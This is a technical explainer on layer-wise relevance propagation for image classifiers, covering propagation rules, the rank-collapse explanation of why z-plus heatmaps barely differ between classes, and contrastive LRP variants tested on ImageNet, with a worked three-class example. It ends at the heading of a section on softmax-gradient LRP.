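# Contrastive, softmax-gradient and relative-attribution variants of layer-wise relevance propagation

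## How relevance propagation works and why positive-only rules give every class the same map

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single decisions of a neural network. For an image classifier, it produces a heatmap showing how much of a class score the method assigns to each pixel. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and tried it on handwritten digits and on an existing network for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. LRP works on an existing network without retraining. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) timed it at about 200 explanations per second on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 weight layers, compared with about six for integrated gradients, a competing method that adds up gradients at many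 points.

Under the rules that practitioners use most for images, LRP produces heatmaps that hardly depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a zebra next to an elephant, the heatmap for "zebra" is nearly the same as the heatmap for "elephant". The maps lack class discrimination, the property that maps for two classes in one image differ in the way the evidence for those classes differs. Proposed remedies include contrastive LRP, softmax-gradient LRP, relative attributing propagation and a change of rule in the upper layers. Whether any of them corrects the fault depends on its cause, which lies in the arithmetic of the backward pass.

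### The backward pass

The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron per class, whose value is the class's logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. LRP conventionally starts from the logit because it is a weighted sum of the activations one layer down and so splits easily into terms, whereas a probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

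Neurons below the output form weighted sums too, and then apply a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative results with zero. In symbols, neuron $j$ computes

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ij}$ the weight between the two neurons and $b_j$ a constant called the bias. The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$.

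LRP makes one pass forward and one pass back. The forward pass runs the image through the network and stores every activation. The backward pass begins with a vector of starting relevance on the output neurons, normally the logit of the class in question and zeros everywhere else. The algorithm splits the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron into portions $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, one for each neuron $i$ that feeds it, and the relevance of a lower neuron is the sum of the portions that arrive there:

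$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The step repeats, layer after layer, down to the pixels.

Bach and colleagues required that the portions neuron $j$ passes down add up to its own relevance, $\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j$. If this holds at every neuron, the total relevance is the same in every layer and the pixel values sum to the logit. This property is called conservation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current that flows into a node also flows out of it. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) writes the shares of one layer as a matrix, with one column for each upper neuron, and defines conservation as every column summing to 1. Biases make conservation slightly inexact. Under the simplest rule, the inputs of neuron $j$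 receive $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$ in total, and the bias absorbs or injects the difference.

Conservation alone guarantees very little, as Bach and colleagues showed with a counterexample. They divided a linear classifier's score among its features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as it, so when the score is positive, a feature that counted heavily against the class appears as evidence for it. Whether the shares explain the classification therefore depends on the rule for dividing the score.

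### The propagation rules

The most obvious rule hands out relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

Its weakness is the denominator. If a neuron receives contributions of 100 and −99.9, they sum to 0.1, and the rule sends down 1,000 times the neuron's relevance along one connection and −999 times along the other. The epsilon rule tames this with a small constant that pushes the denominator away from zero:

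$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses an epsilon of 0.001, which is a typical value. Epsilon absorbs some of the relevance as it propagates, and a very large epsilon absorbs all of it.

The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately. With $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight and $w^-$ for the negative part, it reads

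$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{a_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \ \beta \ge 0.$$

(Bach and colleagues wrote the same family with a plus sign and the constraint $\alpha + \beta = 1$, which is a matter of flipping the sign of beta.) Setting alpha to 1 and beta to 0 removes the negative half altogether and leaves the z-plus rule, also written alpha-1-beta-0:

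$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j.$$

Applying the z-plus rule in every layer is equivalent to excitation backpropagation, a method that was developed separately. The rule has no parameter to tune and, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out, needs no stabilising constant.

Pixels need a rule of their own. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a positive weight means a positive contribution, but pixel values can lie on either side of zero once one has subtracted the mean. If pixel $x_i$ ranges between a lowest value $l_i \le 0$ and a highest value $h_i \ge 0$, the bounded-input rule replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ with

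$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

and shares out relevance in proportion to that:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j.$$

The first term of $q_{ij}$ uses the pixel's distance from the bottom of its range and the second uses its distance from the top, so neither term can be negative and the bounded-input rule is another positive-only rule. Samek and colleagues also describe a gamma rule, which adds $\gamma w_{ij}^+$ to every weight. When $\gamma = 0$, it is the plain signed rule, and as $\gamma$ grows, it approaches z-plus.

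In a ReLU network, the plain signed rule gives the gradient of the logit times the input. Suppose that the relevance of every neuron in some layer equals its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation, $R_j = a_j g_j$. For an active neuron $a_j = z_j$, so dividing by $z_j$ cancels the activation and leaves $R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, where the sum runs over active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is the derivative of the logit with respect to $a_i$. An inactive neuron has zero activation, so it has no relevance, and no gradient flows through it. The supposition holds at the output, because the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1, so it also holds in every earlier layer. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) proves this for the epsilon rule in the limit of a vanishing epsilon, with biases included. *Towards better understanding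 of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) extends the result to other activation functions by replacing the derivative of each nonlinearity $f$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$, which equals the derivative for a ReLU.

This equivalence is a large part of why people who work with images prefer positive-only rules, because gradients of deep networks are noisy. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient for "barbell" changed far more between frames than the prediction did. Montavon and colleagues show the same problem in a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. Gradient times input gives all the relevance to one input and then jumps to the other as the two values cross, although the function is continuous. The positive-only rules shift relevance smoothly between the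 inputs. Montavon and colleagues also derive the z-plus and bounded-input rules from their theory of deep Taylor decomposition, which treats each neuron's relevance as a small function and expands it around a point where it is zero. They recommended using these rules by default and switching to alpha 2, beta 1 if negative relevance proved necessary or the heatmaps were too diffuse.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested whether the default setup discriminates between classes on the ImageNet networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. This setup uses the bounded-input rule in the first convolution and the z-plus rule in every layer above it, and skips biases and normalisation layers. For each image they made four heatmaps, one for each of the three most probable classes and one for ten classes drawn at random from the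 top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical, and all of them, including the one for the random classes, showed the salient object in the foreground.

### A three-class example

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this happens. It has three classes: zebra, elephant and sofa. Its penultimate layer has three units, which respond to stripes, a trunk and grass respectively, and their activations for the example image are 2, 2 and 4. The network has no biases.

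| Unit | Activation | Weight and contribution: zebra | Weight and contribution: elephant | Weight and contribution: sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 2, gives 4 | −1, gives −2 | 0, gives 0 |
| Trunk | 2 | −1, gives −2 | 2, gives 4 | 0, gives 0 |
| Grass | 4 | 1, gives 4 | 1, gives 4 | 0.5, gives 2 |
| Logit | | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Zebra and elephant both have a logit of 6, and the softmax gives each a probability of 49.5 per cent, with 0.9 per cent for the sofa. The evidence for the two animals is different. Stripes count as evidence for the zebra and against the elephant, the trunk does the reverse, and grass supports both.

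The explanation for "zebra" starts with a relevance of 6 on the zebra neuron. The plain signed rule returns the contributions themselves, which are 4 for stripes, −2 for trunk and 4 for grass. The alpha 2, beta 1 rule exaggerates them to 6, −6 and 6. The z-plus rule ignores the negative weight of the trunk and splits the 6 evenly between the two positive contributions, giving 3, 0 and 3. All three results sum to 6, so each rule conserves relevance. But z-plus loses the information that the trunk counted against the zebra, and no later propagation step can recover it.

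A layer with only non-negative weights connects the three units to three pixels below them. Propagation divides the relevance of the stripes unit among the pixels in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that of trunk in shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that of grass in shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. These shares depend on the layer's activations and weights and are the same for every class.

For each unit of relevance that starts at the zebra class, z-plus assigns half to stripes and half to grass. The first pixel therefore receives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40, and the other two receive 0.30 each. The following results cover all three classes, both in this network and in a deeper one with a second, identical mixing layer beneath the first.

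| Class | On the units (stripes, trunk, grass) | Pixel map, one mixing layer | Pixel map, two mixing layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.38, 0.36, 0.26 |
| Elephant | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.36, 0.38, 0.26 |
| Sofa | 0, 0, 1 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 |

On the units, zebra and elephant differ by 0.50 in the first position. Each mixing layer shrinks this gap by a factor of five, to 0.10 after one layer and 0.02 after two. The sofa ends up with practically the same map as the two animals, even though the network has almost no evidence for a sofa.

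The factor of five comes from the overlap between the columns of shares. Compared entry by entry, any two columns have 0.8 in common. In effect, the layer leaves one fifth of the incoming relevance where it was and spreads the other four fifths in the fixed proportions 0.3 to 0.3 to 0.2, regardless of where it came from. Only the fifth left in place still carries any difference between the classes. With more layers, every map approaches 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, values set by the mixing layers whether the class is zebra or elephant.

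Averaging may well make the maps both smooth and insensitive to class. A layer that averages heavily evens out the erratic swings of a gradient and also reduces the differences between starting vectors.

### Rank collapse

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this happens in general. Let $Z_l^+$ be the matrix of z-plus shares for layer $l$. Its entries are all non-negative, and the heatmap for a starting relevance $v$ is the product

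$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, v.$$

Only $v$, at the far right of the product, depends on the class, so how much the maps differ between classes depends on how much of $v$ the multiplication preserves.

A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. One can then write it as $C = c\gamma^T$, where the entries of $\gamma$ are the multiples, and

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v).$$

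The bracket is a single number, so any $v$ gives the same picture $c$, made brighter or dimmer, with its sign reversed if the number is negative. People normalise heatmaps before looking at them, which removes the differences in brightness. If relevance is conserved, the number is the sum of the starting relevance, which is the logit. In the limit of many mixing layers, the zebra and elephant maps in the three-class example are each 6 times the fixed picture, and the sofa map is 2 times the fixed picture.

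The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ whose sizes are bounded and allow them to be multiplied in order. No matrix may have a column of zeros, and the sequence must converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Under these conditions, the product $A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots$ converges to a matrix of rank 1. Hajnal in 1976 and Friedland in 2006 proved similar results for square matrices; Sixt and colleagues cover the non-square matrices that arise in networks whose layers differ in width.

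The idea of the proof is geometric. The columns of $A_1$ have no negative entries, so they span a cone within the non-negative orthant. Each column of $A_1 A_2$ is a sum of those columns with non-negative coefficients, so it lies inside the cone. The columns of $A_1 A_2 A_3$ lie inside the cone of $A_1 A_2$ for the same reason, and so on. The cone can never widen, and in all but the excluded cases it narrows to a single direction.

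Sixt and colleagues make this rigorous by tracking the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Each new matrix either raises this cosine or leaves it unchanged, and it cannot exceed 1, so it converges. They show that if the limit were below 1, the cosine would grow infinitely often by a factor that exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, and would therefore grow without bound, which is a contradiction. This contradiction is avoided only if the limit matrix has a zero column, has orthogonal columns, or already has rank 1.

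The argument depends on the coefficients being non-negative. A combination of arrows with a negative coefficient can point outside the cone, so the columns are no longer forced together. This is why gradient times input, whose matrices have entries of both signs, does not collapse. But a few negative entries are not enough to prevent it. Sixt and colleagues found in their measurements that alpha 2, beta 1 still converges.

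The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. Its proof shows only that the cosine rises, which could in principle happen too slowly to matter in a real network with a dozen or several dozen layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as if it covered a single location. Chains of positive matrices approached a single direction exponentially fast, as did chains in which half of the entries were zero, though a little more slowly. After seven multiplications, the columns agreed to within floating-point precision. Similarly, seven mixing layers in the three-class example would shrink the gap between zebra and elephant from 0.50 to 0.0000064. But random matrices are only a stand-in for trained ones, and the theorem's limit doesn't strictly apply to a finite network. The theorem explains the mechanism, but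 showing that it matters in practice requires measurements in trained networks.

### Dense layers and convolutions

The excluded case of orthogonal columns accounts for a difference between kinds of layer. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal exactly when no row has a non-zero entry in both, that is, when the two upper neurons send their relevance to separate sets of lower neurons. Their relevance does not mix, so the difference between them is fully preserved.

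In a dense layer each neuron takes input from every neuron below, so the columns overlap heavily and the theorem applies. A convolution with a 1×1 kernel reads one location of the feature map at a time, so relevance can only pass to the same location in the layer below. Convergence then happens separately at each location. The fine detail there becomes fixed, but the balance between locations can still depend on the class. With the usual 3×3 kernels, neighbouring kernels overlap and relevance spreads sideways with each layer, so the map as a whole converges, though more slowly than in dense layers.

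How much this slowness helps depends on the architecture. VGG-16 ends in three dense layers, so under an all-z-plus rule most of the class information is lost before the relevance reaches a convolution. ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, but its last convolutional stack works on a 7×7 grid, where a few successive 3×3 kernels connect nearly every location to every other. Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence across the whole map there. Montavon and colleagues had observed the dense-layer effect three years earlier, without the theory. They recommended using few fully connected layers, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in them and the heatmap loses its selectivity.

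### The collapse in a trained network

Sixt and colleagues illustrate the result by running alpha-1-beta-0 on VGG-16 twice for the same image, once for the class Persian cat and once for the class King Charles spaniel. They scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the difference, which measures its absolute size, was 0.000371. They do not say whether they summed or averaged over the pixels, but even if they averaged, the maps typically differ by less than a two-thousandth of the colour scale per pixel, which is too little for a reader to see.

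A broader test on 200 images from the ImageNet validation set compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. The score was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, including z-plus, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

Sixt and colleagues seem to be right to reject an earlier explanation, that ReLUs and max-pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small window) make the heatmap pattern the same for every class. Gu and colleagues, who had documented the fault two years before, blamed these layers because they determine which neurons can receive relevance, and do so identically for every class. But the layers' masks don't determine how much relevance each neuron receives. The plain signed rule uses the same masks and pooling choices, and it does not converge. The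 maps in the three-class example also collapse even though it has no inactive unit or pooling layer.

Few people noticed this fault for a long time. Sixt and colleagues suggest that with no correct heatmap to compare against, it is easy to blame an odd explanation on the network. A more important reason is that the images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet mostly show a single object, so a map that always highlights the foreground looks convincing. Exposing the fault takes a second object, or a second question about the same object. In some uses the fault does little harm. For example, one group applied alpha-1-beta-0 to brain scans to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features predict the disease and the image holds little evidence for anything else.

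## Contrastive LRP: subtracting the map of everything that is not the target class

Gu and colleagues obtained nearly identical heatmaps for different classes, but the small differences were informative. Pixels on salient edges received high relevance whatever the target class, while pixels that set one class apart received somewhat more relevance in that class's map than in the others. Comparing two maps should therefore reveal the discriminative pixels. To do this, their method, Contrastive LRP (CLRP), computes one map for the zebra and another for an artificial "non-zebra" class, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive values.

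### Masks and pooling switches

Before proposing contrastive LRP, Gu and colleagues considered whether approximation error caused the fault. The z-plus and bounded-input rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, which keeps only the first-order terms of an expansion, and the missing terms might have carried the class information. Gu and colleagues proved that, under the theory's assumptions, keeping all the higher-order terms yields the same rules. They also rejected one of those assumptions, that each neuron's relevance equals its activation, arguing that it holds only in the last layer.

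Gu and colleagues concluded that the ReLU masks and pooling switches of the forward pass let the same neurons receive relevance whatever the class, an explanation that Sixt and colleagues later rejected. The same pixels would therefore receive some relevance for both the zebra and the elephant, and Gu and colleagues took this set of pixels to be the pattern that a reader sees. They acknowledged that the amounts may differ slightly between classes. In support, they cited earlier work suggesting that almost all the information about an image lies in which activations are non-zero rather than in their exact values.

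CLRP doesn't depend on this diagnosis being right. Subtraction works as long as the part shared by all classes is nearly equal in both maps, so that it cancels, and either rank collapse or fixed masks would make it nearly equal.

### Contrastive excitation backpropagation

Subtracting an opposite class predates CLRP by two years. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced excitation backpropagation in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to locate objects using classifiers. The method describes a random walk from an output neuron down towards the image. At each step, the walk moves from a neuron to one of its inputs with a probability proportional to the input's activation times the connection's weight, and it never follows a connection with a negative weight. The map shows how likely the walk is to visit each location. The step probabilities are the z-plus shares, so the result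 is a z-plus map with a starting relevance of 1.

Like the z-plus rule, excitation backprop can highlight objects of other classes in its map for the target class. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, GoogLeNet's map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each output neuron an imaginary dual with the same incoming weights but reversed signs, so the dual of an elephant detector is a non-elephant detector. Subtracting the dual's map from the detector's map cancels the neurons that matter to both, so those specific to the elephant stand out.

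In the matrix notation of the rank-collapse theorem, let $Z_n^+$ hold the z-plus shares of the last layer and $N_n^+$ the z-plus shares of the same layer with its weights negated. The contrastive map is

$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_{n-1}^+ \,(Z_n^+ - N_n^+)\, v,$$

where $v$ selects the class, and a final step sets negative values to zero. Only the last layer differs between the class and its dual. The algorithm can therefore do the subtraction one layer below the output and send the difference down in a single backward pass. This works because the shares don't depend on the relevance that passes through them, so the map is a linear function of whatever enters at the top.

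To test the method, Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game. The experimenter names a category present in the image and counts a hit if the map's highest point lies within 15 pixels of an object of that category. They used 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 validation images from COCO, where many photographs contain several kinds of object. They also scored a difficult subset, in which the named category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The results below are mean accuracies in per cent.

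| Network and images | All images: plain | All images: contrastive | Difficult subset: plain | Difficult subset: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, VOC | 76.9 | 80.0 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| GoogLeNet, VOC | 79.3 | 85.1 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| VGG-16, COCO | 39.5 | 49.6 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| GoogLeNet, COCO | 43.6 | 53.8 | 37.1 | 48.3 |

On the difficult images, the contrast adds between 11 and 12 points in every row. This is fairly direct evidence of class discrimination, because a map that only finds the foreground will often point at the wrong object in these images. However, the evidence is about coarse location, because Zhang and colleagues read the maps off an intermediate layer and enlarged them to the size of the image.

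They also tried the dual on other methods. If a map shows the size of the gradient, the dual's map is identical, and the subtraction leaves nothing. With class activation mapping, which adds up the last feature maps using the class's own weights, the dual's map is the negative of the original, so subtracting it doesn't move the highest point. The dual did help deconvolution, which discards negative signals as it works down through the network. Its accuracy on the difficult VOC images with GoogLeNet rose from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent. The dual thus helps methods that discard negative evidence by restoring some of it. A connection with a negative weight gets no share in the elephant's map but does get one in the dual's map, which the subtraction turns into negative relevance.

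The contrast made localization worse in a separate test, where Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region and compared it with the true box around the dominant object in ImageNet images. The plain map failed in 38.7 per cent of cases and the contrastive map in 57.0 per cent. They explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most discriminative part of an object, so its box is too small.

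### Two opposites of a class

Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to LRP and carried it all the way down to the pixels. If $R$ is the LRP map of the target class and $R_{\mathrm{dual}}$ the LRP map of its opposite, then

$$R_{\mathrm{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\mathrm{dual}}),$$

where the maximum applies to each pixel separately. They proposed two versions, which differ only in how they construct the opposite.

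CLRP1 uses the rival classes. It takes the score of the target class, spreads it evenly over all the other output neurons, and propagates it down from there. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, restate this as a choice of starting relevance. With $N$ classes and a target $t$ whose logit is $z_t$, output neuron $k$ starts with

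$$R_k = \begin{cases} z_t & \text{if } k = t, \\ -\dfrac{z_t}{N-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

By linearity, one backward pass from this vector gives $R - R_{\mathrm{dual}}$. On ImageNet, each of the 999 non-target classes receives about 0.1% of the penalty. If the target is a zebra standing next to an elephant, the elephant class therefore receives no more of the penalty than any class absent from the picture. CLRP1 can still remove the elephant from the zebra's map, because under the z-plus rule the maps of absent classes also show the elephant.

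CLRP2 uses the dual defined by Zhang and colleagues. It keeps the target neuron, reverses the signs of the weights that feed it, and propagates the same score down from there. It does not use the weights of the other classes. CLRP2 differs from contrastive excitation backpropagation only in its scale and its treatment of the lowest layers.

Both versions rely on conservation. The map and its dual start with the same total, $z_t$, and the propagation rules preserve it because the backward pass skips the biases. Each map therefore sums to $z_t$ over the pixels, and their difference sums to zero. If one total were larger, the shared part of the picture would not cancel, so other methods have to rescale the two maps before subtracting them. Gu and colleagues object that such scaling depends heavily on the maximum of the map, which may be a single noisy pixel. This is a fair objection to dividing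 by the maximum, but Zhang and colleagues divided by the sum of absolute values when they applied the contrast to deconvolution, and a single pixel affects that sum much less.

Zhang and colleagues had already measured how much the balance matters by removing the factor that makes the shares of each neuron sum to 1 and passing the contrastive signal down as before. Accuracy on the difficult VOC images fell from 72.3 to 41.6 per cent. When they computed the two unnormalised maps separately and rescaled them before subtracting, accuracy recovered only to 58.1 per cent, slightly below the 60.4 per cent of the plain map with no contrast. A single correction at the end doesn't seem to replace normalising at every neuron.

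### The three-class example under both versions

In the three-class example with one mixing layer, the z-plus map for the zebra is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) per unit of starting relevance. For CLRP1, the dual is the average of the elephant map (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) and the sofa map (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), which is (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). Subtracting the dual from the zebra map leaves (0.10, −0.05, −0.05).

For CLRP2, the zebra's weights of 2, −1 and 1 become −2, 1 and −1. Only the trunk has a positive weight, so it receives all the dual's relevance. The mixing layer spreads this relevance over the pixels as (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), and subtracting this map from the zebra's leaves (0.10, −0.20, 0.10). The results for all three classes before clipping are as follows.

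| Class | CLRP1 | CLRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.10, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.10, −0.20, 0.10 |
| Elephant | −0.05, 0.10, −0.05 | −0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Sofa | −0.05, −0.05, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |

CLRP1 and CLRP2 both separate the two animals, whose z-plus maps looked much alike. They differ on the third pixel, which gets most of its relevance from the grass unit. Clipping leaves only the first pixel in the zebra's CLRP1 map, while its CLRP2 map keeps the first and third pixels at equal strength.

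The two versions disagree because they compare different things. Grass adds 4 to the zebra's logit, as much as the stripes do, so CLRP2 keeps it. CLRP2 keeps the grass in the elephant's map for the same reason. CLRP1 compares what grass contributes to the zebra with what it contributes to the average rival, and the zebra's share is no larger. Against the elephant alone, the grass pixel would come out at zero. The sofa's logit comes entirely from grass and pulls the value down to −0.05, although the network gives the sofa a probability of only 0.9 per cent. Iwana and colleagues object to CLRP1 because it penalises every rival equally in this way.

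The sofa row shows an edge case of CLRP2. The sofa has no negative weights, so its dual has no positive weights to determine how the relevance is shared. Zhang and colleagues set the shares to zero in this case, so CLRP2 subtracts nothing and returns the plain z-plus map. A class neuron in VGG-16 has 4,096 inputs, so this should rarely happen in practice.

The example also shows why the totals have to match. If the rivals kept their own logits, 6 for the elephant and 2 for the sofa, the dual would start with 8 against the zebra's 6. The difference would then be (0, −1.2, −0.8), and clipping would leave a blank map. Sixt and colleagues do keep the rivals at their own logits in their version of contrastive LRP, but they correct the imbalance by dividing each map by its sum before subtracting. That gives (0.10, −0.075, −0.025) for the zebra. Their method differs slightly from CLRP1 because rivals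 with high logits count for more in the dual.

### Tests on ImageNet

Gu and colleagues first applied both versions to photographs with several objects, using VGG-16. In pictures containing zebras and elephants, plain LRP highlighted both animals whichever was the target class, while CLRP1 and CLRP2 highlighted only the target animal, even when herds of the two were mixed. They report that across many such images the maps were always class-discriminative but did not make sense for every class. They suspect the cause lies as much in the network as in the method, since VGG-16 learned to assign one label per image and may have picked up biases from its training data.

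The software released by LRP's inventors took about 30 seconds per map for VGG-16 on a CPU. Zhang and colleagues left LRP on VGG-16 out of their comparison because COCO alone would have taken more than 950 hours. Gu and colleagues wrote a GPU version that takes 0.18 seconds per map, which was fast enough to test on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

The CLRP evaluation used a harder version of the pointing game, because pointing at the centre of the image scores surprisingly well on ImageNet. This version keeps the strongest pixels until they account for a chosen percentage of the map's energy (the sum of all its values). The map scores a hit if the kept pixels lie inside the box around the target object. Accuracy drops as this percentage rises, because some of the kept energy is more likely to fall outside the box. Both versions of CLRP scored consistently and clearly better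 than plain LRP on AlexNet and VGG-16. They also beat the plain gradient, and they beat guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that also blocks negative signals on the way back) except on VGG-16 at high thresholds.

The three-class example shows that the two ways of modelling the opposite class are not equivalent in general. Gu and colleagues take the two versions' similar accuracy on VGG-16 as a sign that they are equivalent, but two maps can both stay inside the box and still differ in which parts of the object they mark as important. Most ImageNet images also contain no second object that could reveal the difference.

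In the other test, an ablation, Gu and colleagues found the highest point in each image's map for the correct class and replaced the 9×9 patch around it with the average pixel values at that position across the dataset. They ran the network again and recorded how far the activation of the class neuron fell. A larger drop means the patch mattered more to the class.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
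| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| CLRP1 | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |

On AlexNet, CLRP1 improves on LRP by 29 per cent and CLRP2 by 25 per cent. On VGG-16 the improvements shrink to 3.5 and 5.4 per cent, and CLRP1 is barely ahead of the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation leads on VGG-16 by a wide margin, even though Gu and colleagues describe its maps as non-discriminative, so the drop can't measure class discrimination alone. They left GoogLeNet out of both tests because the zero-padding in its convolutions distorted the maps.

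In a more direct, independent test, Iwana and colleagues ran the same kind of ablation on VGG-16, but for the class with the second-highest probability, which is often an object other than the one in the label. Masking the highest point of the plain LRP map made this second class more probable, which suggests that the point lay on the main object and that masking it removed evidence for a competing class. They report no such rise for CLRP. CLRP also did better than guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a coarse map for the class, at every patch size.

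### Explaining single neurons

The same subtraction works for a neuron inside the network. Gu and colleagues took an image that VGG-16 classifies as a toyshop and made maps for eight active neurons in fc1, the first dense layer above the convolutions. All eight neurons can receive input from the whole image, so their positions can't explain any differences between the maps.

Plain LRP gave almost the same map for all eight neurons. Relevance from fc1 passes through only one dense layer before it reaches the convolutions, and without the two dense layers above, the maps of VGG-16 can become nearly indistinguishable. The CLRP2 maps differed, and showed three neurons responding mainly to a toy lion, a gorilla and a monkey, two others to the eye of an elephant and to a bird, one to a panda, and the last two both to a tiger. CLRP1 could not be used here because the other neurons of a hidden layer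 don't add up to the opposite of the chosen one, as "all other classes" might for a target class.

Gu and colleagues checked these maps by masking the 9×9 patch with the highest relevance in each map and measuring the change in all eight neurons. The largest drop was often in the neuron whose map was used to choose the patch, and other neurons and patch sizes gave similar results. They also found that many active neurons share the same map. The test used only one image, but foreground detection explains its result less easily than it explains the results on ImageNet classes, because masking a patch chosen only for being in the foreground would not be expected to affect the matching neuron most.

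### Later versions and the problem of similar classes

Object detectors have the same difficulty. In *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019) studied SSD, a network that outputs class scores for many candidate boxes and four offsets that adjust each box's centre, width and height. For a detected dog, the z-plus maps for "dog" and "cat" were almost the same. Their method assigns a relevance of 1 to the target class, propagates it down one layer with the z-plus rule, subtracts the average relevance that the other classes would send to the same neurons, and continues with z-plus to the pixels. Because z-plus propagation is linear in the relevance, this is CLRP1 with a different scale, except that they keep the negative values and show them in another colour.

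The offsets needed a further change because a negative offset is also a prediction, such as a shift to the left. Tsunakawa and colleagues propagate along positive contributions if the offset is positive and along negative contributions if it is negative, and then subtract an average of the class relevance. They applied this to a dog that the detector had labelled as a sheep and enclosed in a box that reached too far left and too high, producing separate maps for the wrong label and each of the four offsets. Bargal (2018) extended contrastive excitation backpropagation to recurrent networks that process video, where a single backward pass locates the evidence in both space and time.

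In the introduction to his dissertation, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, Gu (2022) repeats that LRP maps are almost identical across classes and gives the same subtraction formula. He describes only the CLRP1 construction there and omits the explanation based on masks and switches. He doesn't address Sixt and colleagues' objection that subtraction leaves the underlying convergence in place.

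The 2018 paper acknowledged that CLRP gives similar maps for similar classes, so it can't explain why a network chose one breed or species over another. Iwana and colleagues saw the same problem with the water ouzel, one of about 60 bird classes in ImageNet. For CLRP1, a possible reason is that the penalty is spread evenly over all the other classes. The other birds together receive only about 6 per cent of it, and the rest falls on dogs, vehicles, furniture and other non-bird classes. Features that all birds share therefore survive the subtraction almost intact, and the map shows what makes the animal a bird more than what makes it a water ouzel.

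## Softmax-gradient LRP: subtracting rival classes in proportion to their probability

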